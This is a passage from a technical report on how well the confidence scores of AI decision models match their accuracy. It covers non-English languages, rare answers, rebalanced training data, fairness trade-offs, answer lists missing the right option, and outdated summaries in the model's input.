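| Indonesian | −2.3 | −0.8 | 93.4% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

Of 1,000 English items, the average model accepted about 850 and got about 43 of those wrong. Of 1,000 Tamil items, it accepted about 800 and got 80 wrong. The threshold rejected more answers in Tamil, but not nearly enough to keep the error rate among accepted answers at 5%. These averages probably understate the problem, because a language model had translated about a fifth of the items, and those translations were easier than human ones.

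A developer can label some Tamil cases and use them to raise the threshold for Tamil. Accuracy above the new threshold, measured on the remaining items, was 93.4% with 50 labelled items, 94.5% with 200 and 94.8% with 500. But coverage fell to 60%, because the models' confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in Tamil, which a new threshold can't fix. Their AUROC was 0.853 on the Tamil items, compared with 0.895 on the English versions.

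The mismatch between accuracy and confidence also depended on the task. On reasoning tasks, both fell by 1.4 points. On Swahili safety tasks, where a model judges whether a text is harmful or toxic, accuracy fell by about 15 points but confidence by only about 3, so overconfidence grew by 11.6 points. Such a model would often misjudge harmful Swahili text while reporting nearly as much confidence as it does in English.

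Much of the Swahili result must come from one toxicity dataset, RTP-LX, on which accuracy fell by 37 points. Local annotators labelled the RTP-LX texts in each language, and *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026), a benchmark covering 122 languages, reports that 54% of the toxicity labels it compared differ from the English label for the same text. The models may therefore have understood the Swahili but failed to predict how Swahili speakers would judge it. Either way, the scores would mislead a company that moderates Swahili messages.

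### The base model and the training data

The average for Tamil combines two different groups of models. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. One developer had published one model built on Qwen3.8 and another built on Gemma 4, and the first lost 15.0 points while the second lost 3.0. Across all the models and languages, the language and the base model together explained 94% of the variation in accuracy loss.

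A model's rank on the English-based leaderboard was a poor guide to its accuracy over all 14 languages. The model ranked 17th was the most accurate, and the one ranked 2nd came 13th.

Du and colleagues then ran 81 training experiments of their own. Most of the runs used 24,000 examples, and in some they replaced part of the English data with Tamil. The table shows how many points less accurate each model was in Tamil than in English.

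| Decision training | Qwen3.8 | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 16.3 | 3.9 |
| English only | 19.6 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| 2,000 Tamil examples | 13.9 | 12.3 | 4.8 |
| 8,000 Tamil examples | 11.9 | 10.8 | 5.4 |

The models already differed before the additional training, so the weakness in Tamil comes from their earlier training on general text. A shortage of examples explains part of the weakness, because training on 2,000 Tamil examples reduced Qwen3.8's loss by more than a quarter. The next 6,000 reduced it much less. Gemma 4 had little room to improve, and its results changed by no more than the variation Du and colleagues treat as noise.

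Gemma 4 had a different problem. Before decision training, its confidence was 0.2 points higher outside English than in English, although its accuracy was 2.8 points lower. This looks like borrowing from the majority, since its confidence was about the same in every language. Decision training made its confidence follow accuracy more closely but did not reduce the accuracy loss. Overconfidence was 3.0 points higher outside English than in English before decision training, 2.1 points higher after training on English data alone, and 1.1 points higher after training with examples in all 13 other languages.

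Training on English examples could also raise or lower a model's accuracy in Tamil. When Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.8 on English data for tasks it hadn't been trained on before, its accuracy on Tamil mathematics rose from 56% to 84%, even though the training data contained no Tamil mathematics. But in the same runs, its accuracy at judging whether a Tamil passage was relevant to a query fell from 94% to 67%. The English results for that task changed by no more than 3 points, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the drop.

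### Jev in Indonesian regional languages

In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) got a different result for Jev. They compared its answers in Indonesian with its answers to the same sentences in regional languages such as Javanese, Madurese and Buginese. Before opening the test data, they registered predictions that Jev would have a higher calibration error in the regional languages and that its confidence would be worse at ranking its errors there.

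They tested the ranking with the same kind of measure as TypedBench, an average error rate calculated by accepting the most confident answers first. The table shows how each measure changed from Indonesian to the regional languages. Positive numbers mean that results were worse in the regional languages.

| Task | ECE | Confidence minus accuracy | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, ten regional languages | −0.036 | −0.040 | +0.058 |
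| Sentiment, seven regional languages | −0.020 | −0.023 | +0.039 |
| Emotion, seven regional languages | +0.010 | +0.017 | +0.090 |

The calibration error was lower on both sentiment tests, and its increase on the emotion test was within the range of chance. This was because Jev's confidence fell, on average, roughly in line with its accuracy, not because Jev handled the regional languages well. Its accuracy rose by 37 points when Fadli and colleagues gave it the Indonesian original instead of the Buginese sentence.

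The prediction about ranking came true on all three tests, but the measure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The measure is an average error rate, so it rises when accuracy falls, even if the ranking stays perfect. If every right answer ranks above every wrong one and the overall error rate is e, the average is e + (1 − e)·ln(1 − e). That is 0.005 at 90% accuracy and 0.050 at 70%, an increase about as large as some of those in the table. Some of the deterioration may therefore come from lower accuracy rather than worse ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on the error rate in this way, so the drop in AUROC that Du and colleagues measured is better evidence of worse ranking, though they tested other models.

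The two studies disagree even when compared on the same calibration measure. The table's third column shows the change in confidence minus accuracy, which Du and colleagues also used. That difference rose by 1.6 points on average in their study and fell by 4.0 and 2.3 points on the Indonesian sentiment tests.

The choice of baseline could explain a little of the difference. Fadli and colleagues compared the regional languages with Indonesian, where a model may already be more overconfident than in English. But the open models were only 1.5 points more overconfident in Indonesian than in English. If Jev is similar, the results for regional sentiment would still look better than those of Du and colleagues.

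Differences between models probably contribute. Du and colleagues, who didn't test Jev, found that even models with the same base differed in how well their confidence followed their accuracy. For the best of them, overconfidence grew by only 0.1 points outside English.

The tasks also differ, since the parallel items of Du and colleagues included no sentiment or emotion questions. XDecideBench gives the best indication of how much the task matters, because Šuppa and Kopčan ran several commercial models, including Jev, on two tasks in the same 12 languages. They set each model's confidence threshold to give a 5% error rate in English. On XNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, error rates rose to between 7.8% and 12.4% even in German and French, and were higher still in languages with little text on the web. On MASSIVE, a set of requests to a voice assistant,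 error rates mostly stayed near 5%, but fewer answers met the threshold than in English. For Jev, 46.8% of answers met it in English and 10.8% in Swahili.

So the same threshold rule can let through more errors on one task and automate less on another. Differences between tasks could therefore plausibly explain much of the disagreement, but Šuppa and Kopčan warn that they can't separate the effect of the task from that of translation quality. The Indonesian result is encouraging about Jev's confidence on sentiment, but it shouldn't be generalised to other questions. Fadli and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found three times as much calibration error in Russian as in English.

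Two other studies give reasons for caution about Jev in particular. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) used English examples to set rules meant to guarantee 95% accuracy, and repeated this 2,000 times with different draws of examples. On MASSIVE requests, accuracy fell below 95% in 86% of the draws in Afrikaans and in all of them in Amharic, though these figures don't measure how far below. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), Jev judged whether proposed answers to knowledge questions were right. When its judgement differed between English and another language, the English judgement was more often correct.

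### Equal thresholds and unequal automation

Even when accepted answers are reliable in every language, speakers of some languages may get fewer automatic replies than others. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 MASSIVE requests in 51 languages to services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, with a confidence threshold of 0.90. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna correctly recognised a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese. Its confidence was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic reply.

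For all three services, when the answers were correct in both English and another language, the English version passed the confidence threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. Overall, 59% of GPT-6 Luna's answers passed in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. In every language, at most 8.2% of the answers that passed were wrong.

The difference did not show up in GPT-6 Luna's ECE, which was 0.040 in English and between 0.022 and 0.057 in the other languages. None of these ECEs differed clearly enough from the English one to rule out chance. A calibrated model can still be less confident in one language than in another. If it gives most English answers a confidence of 0.95 and most Swahili answers 0.75, and is right that often in each, it is calibrated in both. But a threshold of 0.90 would accept most of the English answers and few of the Swahili ones.

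Part of the gap comes from lower accuracy in the other languages, so Yao and colleagues recalculated coverage as if 75% of the answers were right in every language. English still led by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When they gave each language its own threshold, fitted to an error rate of 5%, English coverage was 17 to 19 points above the average of the others. Separate thresholds can make error rates similar, and some procedures can guarantee this with enough labels, but neither gives every language the same amount of automation.

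Translating the requests into English before sending them to the service helped more, reducing the gap at the 0.90 threshold to between 0.8 and 1.4 points and raising accuracy. With separate thresholds for a 5% error rate, English still led by 6.7 to 13.7 points. Translation also raised GPT-6 Luna's error rate on accepted Swahili requests from 5.8% to 7.1%.

Human translators had produced the MASSIVE requests from English originals, so translating them back could have given English an unfair advantage. Yao and colleagues checked this with requests that speakers of 16 African languages had written in those languages. Among requests answered correctly in both versions, human translations into English passed the threshold 25 to 33 percentage points more often than the originals. English therefore had an advantage even when it was the translation.

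Translating the input can also lower accuracy. When Fadli and colleagues used a smaller model to translate regional sentences into Indonesian, Jev's accuracy fell in 6 of 13 tests. Accuracy on Buginese rose by 11.7 points, because Jev was so weak in that language that even a poor translation helped. A simple classifier matched Jev on Buginese sentiment after training on 25 labelled sentences, but needed more than 500 to match it in each of the other nine regional languages.

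### When the answer is rare

A rare answer can have the wrong probability even when the top option's probability is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 tickets a probability of 0.90 for billing, 0.09 for technical support and 0.01 for safety. The correct answer is billing for 900 tickets, technical support for 60 and safety for 40. The top-option ECE is zero, but safety problems are four times as common as the model predicts. A program that alerts the safety team only when the safety probability is above 0.03 would miss all 40.

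Class-wise calibration rules this out by applying the condition to every option k separately:

P(the answer is k | probability of k = q) = q.

*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) calls top-option calibration the weakest notion of calibration. A developer who cares about a rare option should check whether that option's probabilities are calibrated, including the low ones.

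A small calibration error can be large relative to a rare answer's true frequency. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Jev had a pooled calibration error of only 0.023. But it gave an average probability of 4.8% that a crash report contained a given fact, while the facts were present 2.7% of the time. An agency that added up these probabilities to count crashes would overcount by about 80%.

Part of the overestimate for rare facts comes from rounding. Jev never returned a probability below 1% in 2.4 million answers, so its average can't fall below that, however rare the fact is. Human coders found a mention of pregnancy in about 0.2% of reports, while Jev's average probability was 1.2%. Most of that average came from reports that received the minimum score. Fixing this would require finer steps or a later correction, however much the model's judgement improved.

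A model can have high overall accuracy and still be unreliable when it gives a rare answer, because "no" is nearly always right. About 1% of the reports described a vehicle going the wrong way, and when Jev gave this a probability above 0.50, human coders agreed only 42% of the time. To judge how reliable a rare "yes" is, a developer has to check the cases the model flags.

Measuring calibration only on the true cases can make a model look worse calibrated than it is. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested models that predict 25 medical conditions from hospital records and chest X-rays. The models that combined both sources had an overall ECE of only 0.021 to 0.025, but the paper reports severe miscalibration for rare conditions. However, its class-wise measure groups patients by whether they have the condition. If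 a model gives 1,000 patients a probability of 0.10 and 100 of them have the condition, the model is calibrated, but it appears to be off by 0.90 when measured only on those 100.

Their result on deferral doesn't rely on that measure. One model separated patients with a condition from those without it with an AUROC of 0.739 when it had to judge everyone. When it could leave its least certain cases to a doctor, its AUROC averaged only 0.705 over a range of thresholds, so its uncertainty was a poor guide to which cases a doctor should see.

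Methods that return several possible answers can miss rare ones too. Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to build sets of answers that contain the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) applied it to chemical compounds. In one dataset, where the rare class made up 16% of compounds, the sets contained the truth for only 38.9% of that class. In another, where the rare class made up 8%, they did so for only 4.2%. The sets can still meet the overall target if they contain the truth more often than required for the common class. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the rare-class figures to 89.4% and 94.6%.

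### Rebalancing the training data

Developers often deal with a rare answer by training the model on equal numbers of each answer. This can help the model recognise the rare answer, but it also changes the base rate in the training data. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) measured the effect on five public datasets with two kinds of model that combine many decision trees. In the most unequal dataset, the common answer was 70 times as frequent as the rare one. Discarding cases with the common answer until both were equally frequent raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395.

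Liu attributes most of that increase to the size of the training set, which was down to about 50 examples. As a control, Liu trained a model on another balanced sample of that size and got nearly the same ECE, 0.397. But the control also had a base rate of 50%, so it doesn't show whether the small sample or the balancing caused the increase. The changed base rate could explain the whole result. A model that had learned nothing from the balanced data would give every case a probability of 0.50, and since the true rate was 1.4%, its ECE would be about 0.49.

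Other ways of rebalancing did less harm. SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial examples of the rare answer by blending real ones, raised the average ECE over the five datasets from 0.052 to 0.061. A correction fitted on separate labelled cases then lowered it to 0.021. Giving rare examples more weight in training raised the ECE only to 0.058.

That last result may not apply to neural networks, including the decision models. In a deep decision tree, each example can end up in its own branch, so its weight hardly matters, whereas a neural network has to trade examples off against each other. When Lechuga López and colleagues gave rare conditions more weight in a neural network, its ECE rose from 0.021 to 0.049, but the change helped with deferral, raising the average AUROC from 0.705 to 0.764. A developer who fine-tunes an open decision model on rebalanced data may therefore get a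 better ranking but will probably need to correct the probabilities afterwards.

Researchers have rarely checked for this side effect. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 experimental studies of the method and found none that reported a calibration measure.

### Calibration within groups and equal error rates

A model can be perfectly calibrated within every group and still make some kinds of error more often in one group than in another. Suppose 50% of the English tickets are refund requests, but only 32% of the Welsh ones are. The model gives each ticket a score of either 0.80 or 0.20, and both scores are calibrated in both languages. The program treats a ticket scored at 0.80 as a refund request.

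| 1,000 tickets in each language | English | Welsh |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.80 | 500, of which 400 are refund requests | 200, of which 160 are refund requests |
| Scored 0.20 | 500, of which 100 are refund requests | 800, of which 160 are refund requests |
| Refund requests missed | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |
| Other tickets wrongly flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (6%) |

A score of 0.80 means the same thing in both languages, but the program misses half of the Welsh refund requests and only a fifth of the English ones. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why such differences are unavoidable. Let b be the base rate, v the share of flagged cases that are right and m the share of true cases missed. The share of other cases that the program wrongly flags is then

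b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m).

If two groups have the same v and m but different base rates, this share must differ unless the model makes no errors. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for the average scores of the true cases and of the others. Both papers followed a dispute about whether software that predicts reoffending was unfair to Black defendants.

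The support company therefore has to decide which difference matters more. It could catch the Welsh refund requests it now misses by also flagging Welsh tickets scored at 0.20, but four out of five of the extra flags would be wrong.

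## When the right answer or the evidence is missing

A choice question works only if one of the listed options is right and the state shows which one. The first condition fails when a journalist asks the support desk for an interview, which is an out-of-scope case because none of the three teams is the right answer. The second fails when the right team is listed but the ticket leaves out the fact that decides between teams, or gives an outdated version of it. Decision models often answer such questions with high confidence, and adding a "none of the above" option only partly prevents this.

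### What softmax discards

Suppose a model gives an ordinary ticket raw scores of 2 for billing, 0 for technical support and −1 for sales, and gives the journalist's request −3, −5 and −6 because every team fits it badly. Each score is 5 lower, but the gaps between them are the same, so softmax returns the same probabilities for both. The table compares these probabilities with what the model would return if it converted each score z separately, using 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), as it would for three unrelated yes/no questions.

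| | Billing | Technical | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ticket, softmax | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Journalist's request, softmax | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary ticket, each score separately | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Journalist's request, each score separately | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

Softmax discards the information about how well any option fits. Customers of a hosted model can't recover it, because they see only the probabilities. A developer who runs an open model can see the raw scores but can't rely on their level. Training computes its penalty from the probabilities, so lowering every score by 5 leaves the penalty unchanged. Training therefore doesn't teach the model to give low scores to a case that no option fits.

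A low top probability is ambiguous too, since it can mean either that the options are close or that the model has learned nothing about such tickets. These two cases need different responses from a reviewer. If a disputed charge gets 0.48 for billing and 0.47 for a fraud team because either could handle it, the reviewer can pick one. The burning home battery might get the same two numbers for technical support and sales, but it may need a new rule or a team that isn't on the list.

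The closed list also causes trouble when more than one option is right. The right options have to share a total of 1, so a low probability doesn't show that an option is wrong. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) gives the example of a question about which of two tennis players is older. Two of the ten passages offered contain the players' dates of birth, and the answer requires both, but Jev gave one a probability of 0.93 and the other 0.07. Munot also offered models five identical copies of a right option under random names, so each copy should have received 0.20. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities averaged 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev, depending on the dataset, and 37 to 79 points for Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

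### Requests that fit no option

Software can try to catch out-of-scope requests by looking for low confidence. Rafe and Das describe the top probability as a strong baseline for this, and they tested it by including out-of-scope requests in their benchmark of 150 intents. Jev ranked requests well, with a 0.921 chance of giving a random in-scope request higher confidence than a random out-of-scope one. But at a threshold suited to in-scope requests, it still accepted 31% of the out-of-scope ones. That share fell to 19.5% when the list of intents included an explicit out-of-scope option.

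A model can have high ranking quality and still accept many out-of-scope requests, because ranking quality averages over all thresholds and a company has to use one. Suppose the scores of in-scope and out-of-scope requests had bell-shaped distributions with equal spread. With a ranking quality of 0.921, a threshold that let through 31% of out-of-scope requests would keep about 93% of in-scope ones. A threshold strict enough to let through only 5% of out-of-scope requests would keep about 64% of in-scope ones, so the company would have to send more than a third of its in-scope requests to people.

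A classifier trained on the task's own labels has the same difficulty if those labels cover only in-scope requests, because it also divides a total of 1 among the known answers. Sharma and colleagues cite a comparison by Rodrigues and colleagues on CLINC150, a public set of requests with 150 intents. A trained classifier did as well as language models overall, but the language models recognised more out-of-scope requests. Adding labelled out-of-scope examples to the training data can help, but it teaches the classifier only about the kinds of request that someone thought to collect.

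Jev did worse in TypedBench, where Sharma and colleagues removed the correct option themselves and offered "none of the above" instead. The Kev models and the English version of Laya chose it almost always, the other version of Laya about three-quarters of the time, and Jev only about half the time. When neither the correct option nor "none of the above" was offered, Jev was nearly as confident as on ordinary items, and its confidence distinguished these items from ordinary ones less well than any other model's did.

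The type of out-of-scope case probably explains part of the contrast with Jev's ranking quality of 0.921. A request that belongs to none of 150 intents may not closely resemble any of them. But when someone deletes the billing team from a list, a ticket about a double charge still partly matches other options, such as cancellations, and one of these can easily score far above the rest. The same thing happens whenever a company forgets to include an option.

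Munot's lists with no right option produced similar results. They covered 995 requests that none of the offered tools suited and 153 court cases in which none of the ten listed articles of the European Convention on Human Rights had been violated. Jev and d1 answered every question, with an average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87 depending on the model and dataset, whereas an even split would give each option 0.10. Rejecting answers below 0.90 would stop many of these answers, but a threshold of 0.50 could let most of them through.

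### Adding "none of the above"

TypeSafe recommends including an "other" or "none of the above" option so that Jev can reject the list. This option shares the total probability with the others. To rank it first, the model has to determine that all the others are wrong, which can be harder than picking the best of them.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, tested this on 2,382 medical questions from four datasets. Each question had more than three options. They replaced the right answer with "none of the above" and left the other options alone. For a patient whose scan shows an inflamed appendix, for example, they would replace "appendicitis" and keep inflammation of the gallbladder, pancreas and bowel. Jev 1.13 answered 77.6% of the original questions correctly and 65.6% of the altered ones. When it had answered the original question correctly,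 it chose "none of the above" in the altered version 70% of the time, averaged over the four datasets.

Accuracy on ordinary questions was a poor guide to how well a model recognized that the right answer was missing. Gemma 4 31B scored 82.3% when the right answer was listed, almost five points higher than Jev, but it scored 65.9% when the answer was missing, about the same as Jev. Of the 23 models tested, 21 did worse on the altered questions. The test may overrate models that choose "none" too readily, because "none" was the right answer to every altered question.

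Du, Zhao and colleagues then kept the right answer on the list and added an option to abstain, which a model should use when it is likely to be wrong. Jev abstained on about 4.5% of questions. Its accuracy on the rest was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points higher than its original accuracy on all the questions, depending on the version. The gain would have been about 3.5 points if it had abstained only on questions it would have got wrong. Adding the option also made its other answers slightly worse, lowering its accuracy on the questions it still answered by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

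### Why rejecting a list is harder than choosing from it

Jev's difficulty with missing answers is easiest to study in arithmetic, where the right answer is beyond dispute. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) gave Jev 100 sums such as 674 + 27 − 60, each with three candidate answers and the option "None". Jev chose the right answer 99% of the time when it was listed, but chose "None" only 7% of the time when all three candidates were wrong. For 674 + 27 − 60, which equals 641, it chose 639 from 642, 639 and 644.

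Jev could detect the errors when the question took a different form. The table shows how often it handled the whole list correctly. In the rows with separate questions, a list counted as correct only if all three judgements were right.

| How the question was put | Right answer listed | Right answer missing |
|---|---|---|
| One choice among three candidates and "None" | 99% | 7% |
| The same, rejecting the list if "None" has at least 0.03 | 97% | 79% |
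| Three choice questions, each with the options true and false | 61% | 27% |
| Three yes/no questions | 97% | 99% |
| One choice, with the result of the sum given in the state | 100% | 100% |

When given the result, Jev reliably chose "None". It also rejected nearly every wrong list when asked a yes/no question about each candidate. Three true/false choice questions with the same wording did far worse, so splitting up the question isn't enough by itself. TypeSafe must therefore process or calibrate answers to yes/no questions differently from answers to choice questions, which fits Porcedda's finding that Jev's choice probabilities are more extreme.

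Jev seems to accept wrong candidates that are close to the right answer. On inventory problems, it rejected only 20% of the lists when the wrong candidates were within 5 of the right answer, and 88% when they were off by about 200. With yes/no questions, rejection instead fell from 100% for the near candidates to 84% for the far ones, and Zhong and colleagues don't explain why. The problem also depends on the task. Jev never failed on 64 questions about refund policy and 64 about logical eligibility, whether the right answer was listed or missing.

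A threshold on the probability of "None" helps because this probability tends to be higher when the answer is missing, even if another option is more probable. Zhong and colleagues chose the threshold on 20 separate problems. For sums, the best value was only 0.03, which means that software rejects the list even when Jev gives "None" a 3% chance. The same value suited purchase totals, where it raised correct rejections from 24% to 79% but lowered accuracy on complete lists from 94% to 86%. For calculations with times, the best value was 0.13. A developer therefore needs labelled cases with missing answers for each kind of question. Even with a threshold chosen this way, a fifth of the incomplete lists of sums were not rejected.

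Yes/no questions don't always work either. With sums of five operations, Jev got all three judgements right on only 66% of the incomplete lists and 58% of the complete ones. Yes/no questions can also lose their advantage if the developer rescales the yes probabilities to sum to one. Du, Zhao and colleagues used such rescaling to choose among medical options, and it made Jev's most confident answers more reliable. But if three options get yes probabilities of 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01, rescaling turns the 0.08 into 0.80. To catch a missing answer, the software has to check the probabilities before rescaling them.

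### Missing legal authority

*Commit or Abstain?* gives the clearest measurement of what a model loses by being cautious, because it mixed questions with and without a right answer. Each question shows a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case. The model has to choose which of five holdings (legal points decided by a case) the court cited the earlier case for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, the study replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Every question had a sixth option, that none of the holdings applied.

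| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right | Ranking quality of the "none" probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.784 |
| Liquid AI's d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% | 0.856 |
| Perplexity's pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% | 0.887 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8% | 9.5% | 0.726 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, a text-generating model | 37.8% | 4.2% | – |

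When no listed holding was right, Jev chose a wrong one least often, but mainly because it chose "none" so readily. The last column shows how well the probability of "none" separated incomplete lists from complete ones, and both d1-ultra and pplx-decider did better than Jev. Lowering the threshold for "none" would make those two models more cautious, with fewer false alarms than Jev. The six text-generating models in the study chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the questions that had no right one, so this weakness isn't specific to decision models.

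Jev was more cautious on these legal questions than on sums, where its rejection rate was 7%. A developer therefore can't assume that Jev generally uses "none" too little or too much.

A "none" answer is also less useful when the right answer is rarely missing. In the study, the right holding was missing from 31% of questions, and about 55% of Jev's "none" answers were right. If it were missing from only 50 of 1,000 questions and Jev's error rates stayed the same, Jev would choose "none" for about 35 of those 50 and about 249 of the other 950. Only 12% of its "none" answers would then be right, and a lawyer who checked them might soon stop taking them seriously.

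Training on the task's own labels gave better separation but didn't remove the errors. The study fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 10,000 labelled questions, some of them with the right holding missing. Its ranking quality was 0.889 and its expected calibration error was low, at 0.023. It still chose a wrong holding in 38.1% of the questions where none of the options was right, which the overall calibration error doesn't show.

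Another remedy is to accept an answer only if two different models agree on it. On its own, Gemini cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of all questions. Accepting its answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option cut this to 9.4%, but the share of questions that a person had to review even though the right holding was listed rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. In the remaining 9.4%, both models made the same mistake. Shared mistakes are a risk when the right answer is missing, because every model often ranks the same remaining option highest. In one example from the study, all six text-generating models chose the same wrong holding.

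Jev does better when the text shows that a question doesn't apply. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev rated whether a chatbot had recovered from its errors in 25 dialogues, with "not applicable" as an option. It chose that option for all seven dialogues where at least two human raters had done so, seven of the eight where one had, and three of the ten where none had. But it answered "No" for the other eight dialogues and was wrong each time.

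### When the deciding fact is missing

A list of answers can be complete even when the evidence doesn't support any one of them. TypedBench tests this with its ticket priority question, which asks for a level from 0 to 4. The rule starts with a level for the problem, then adds 1 if the customer is angry and 1 if the customer has an enterprise account. If an angry customer asks for a new email address on the account, the request starts at level 1 and the anger raises it to 2. The right answer is 3 if the account is an enterprise one and 2 if it isn't, so the evidence has to include the account type to support either answer.

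Sharma and colleagues removed the line stating the account type from tickets, so that levels 2 and 3 fitted equally well. Confidence in each should then have been about 0.50, but Jev gave a single level 0.89 on average. Jev was underconfident on the complete tickets, so its average confidence there must have been below its accuracy of 87.4%. Removing the deciding fact therefore didn't lower its confidence.

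Jev may have assumed that a customer with no stated account type has an ordinary one. A human reader might do the same, and for a real company the assumption could be right most of the time. But a developer can't tell from the number that Jev has made any assumption, and it would be wrong for enterprise customers whose records are incomplete. A developer could check for required fields in ordinary code before calling the model.

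The three Kev models put an average of only 0.28 to 0.51 on their top level. Sharma and colleagues take this as evidence that the models split their probability between the two possible levels. That fits 0.51 but not 0.28, because a model with 0.28 on its top level must spread its probability over at least four levels. The Kev models also applied the priority rule much less accurately than Jev and were underconfident in general, so the missing line probably doesn't explain all of their low confidence.

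*Commit or Abstain?* cites an audit by Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink, which found that Jev's confidence can also stay high when the state contains no information relevant to the answer. Such confidence can still be calibrated if it happens to match the company's base rate, but Jev has no access to that rate unless the state includes it.

### Errors inherited from an outdated summary

Software can look for missing evidence, but an outdated statement leaves no gap to find. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Jev tends to follow such a statement even when the rest of the state contradicts it. The study tested Jev and 23 open configurations on activity logs in which people join and leave projects. Some questions asked what happened to a person on a certain day, and others asked which projects that person belonged to at the end of the log.

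Jev answered every question about a single day correctly. Its accuracy on a person's final list of projects dropped once there were two changes to combine, and after sixteen changes it was between 53% and 80%, depending on the length of the log. Of its 145 wrong answers, 134 were earlier lists for the same person. Other people's similar entries caused the errors, as Jev answered every question correctly when the log contained only the relevant person's entries.

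Confidence was useful for these errors. The probability that Jev gave to the right answer fell to about 0.5 after sixteen changes. Its expected calibration error was only 0.03, and its ranking quality was 0.83.

Jev answered every question correctly when a correct one-line summary of the current list of projects, worked out in advance, was added to the log. Yang and colleagues then left the last change out of the summary. When the outdated list was among the options, Jev chose it in 61% to 100% of cases, although the log above the summary contained the missing change. Jev followed the outdated summary more often in longer logs, in 68% of cases at 1,000 tokens and 93% at 20,000.

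Jev's confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, with a ranking quality of only 0.53. For people with only two changes, ranking quality was 0.26, which means that wrong answers usually had higher confidence than right ones. Raising the confidence threshold for these people would mostly remove right answers. In this comparison, 7 of the 11 models had a ranking quality below 0.5 after an outdated summary, so the problem was not limited to Jev.

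This is probably because the summary makes the question look easy. Jev's confidence falls when it has to combine many entries, but a line that states the answer removes that difficulty. If an earlier program wrote "refund already paid" on a support ticket and the customer replies that the payment never arrived, a model that relies on the note may be very sure that no refund is needed. Its confidence reflects how clearly the note answers the question, even if the note is wrong.

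Asking Jev to check the summary helped only a little. It accepted 91% of the correct summaries but rejected only 62% of the outdated ones. When summaries of logs of 16,000 to 20,000 tokens left out one of two changes, Jev rejected at most 7% of them. On logs of up to 8,000 tokens, Jev rejected 70% of outdated summaries. Qwen3.8-27B rejected 95% when it could write out its reasoning first but only 74% when it had to answer in a single pass, so most of its advantage over Jev came from the reasoning.

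Arguments supplied with the options can also mislead Jev. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested it on questions about what people in a story know, believe or feel. They used 249 questions that Jev had already answered correctly, and it got 96.4% of them right when asked again. When they swapped the reasons for the right answer and a wrong option, so that each appeared with the other option, accuracy fell to 25.3%. With neutral text of the same kind, accuracy was 96.8%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the drop. Software that asks one model to write explanations and a decision model to choose between them could have the same problem.

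### Options for handing a question over

Yang and colleagues also tried letting models pass on questions themselves. They used 738 real decisions, including medical research questions, banking requests and items from the JevBench leaderboard. Jev answered 94.6% correctly and made 40 errors. They then added an option to hand a question to a stronger model if the state didn't settle it reliably, and an instruction to choose that option when unsure.

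Jev chose the option for 12 of the 738 questions (1.6%), and it had got only 3 of those wrong without it. Accuracy on the remaining questions was 94.5%, no better than before. Removing those 12 questions should have raised it to about 94.9%, so adding the option must have turned about three right answers on other questions into wrong ones. Handing over the 12 questions with the lowest confidence instead would have raised accuracy on the rest to 95.5%.

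Jev's probabilities did contain information about which answers were doubtful, with a ranking quality of 0.94 on these real decisions, but Jev didn't use it to choose the hand-off option. One possible reason is that a model trained to find the best-supported answer has had few training examples in which "hand this over" was marked as correct. For ordinary errors, having a program check the confidence score works better than relying on the model to choose the hand-off option.

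Open models can learn to use such an option. Yang and colleagues split the training data of three models in half. They trained a model on one half and had it answer the questions in the other, then swapped the halves and repeated this. They marked the questions it got wrong for hand-off. In a final training run, about half of all questions included the hand-off option, which was the right answer for the marked questions. The table shows the share of their errors that the models handed over.

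| Kind of error | Before training | After training |
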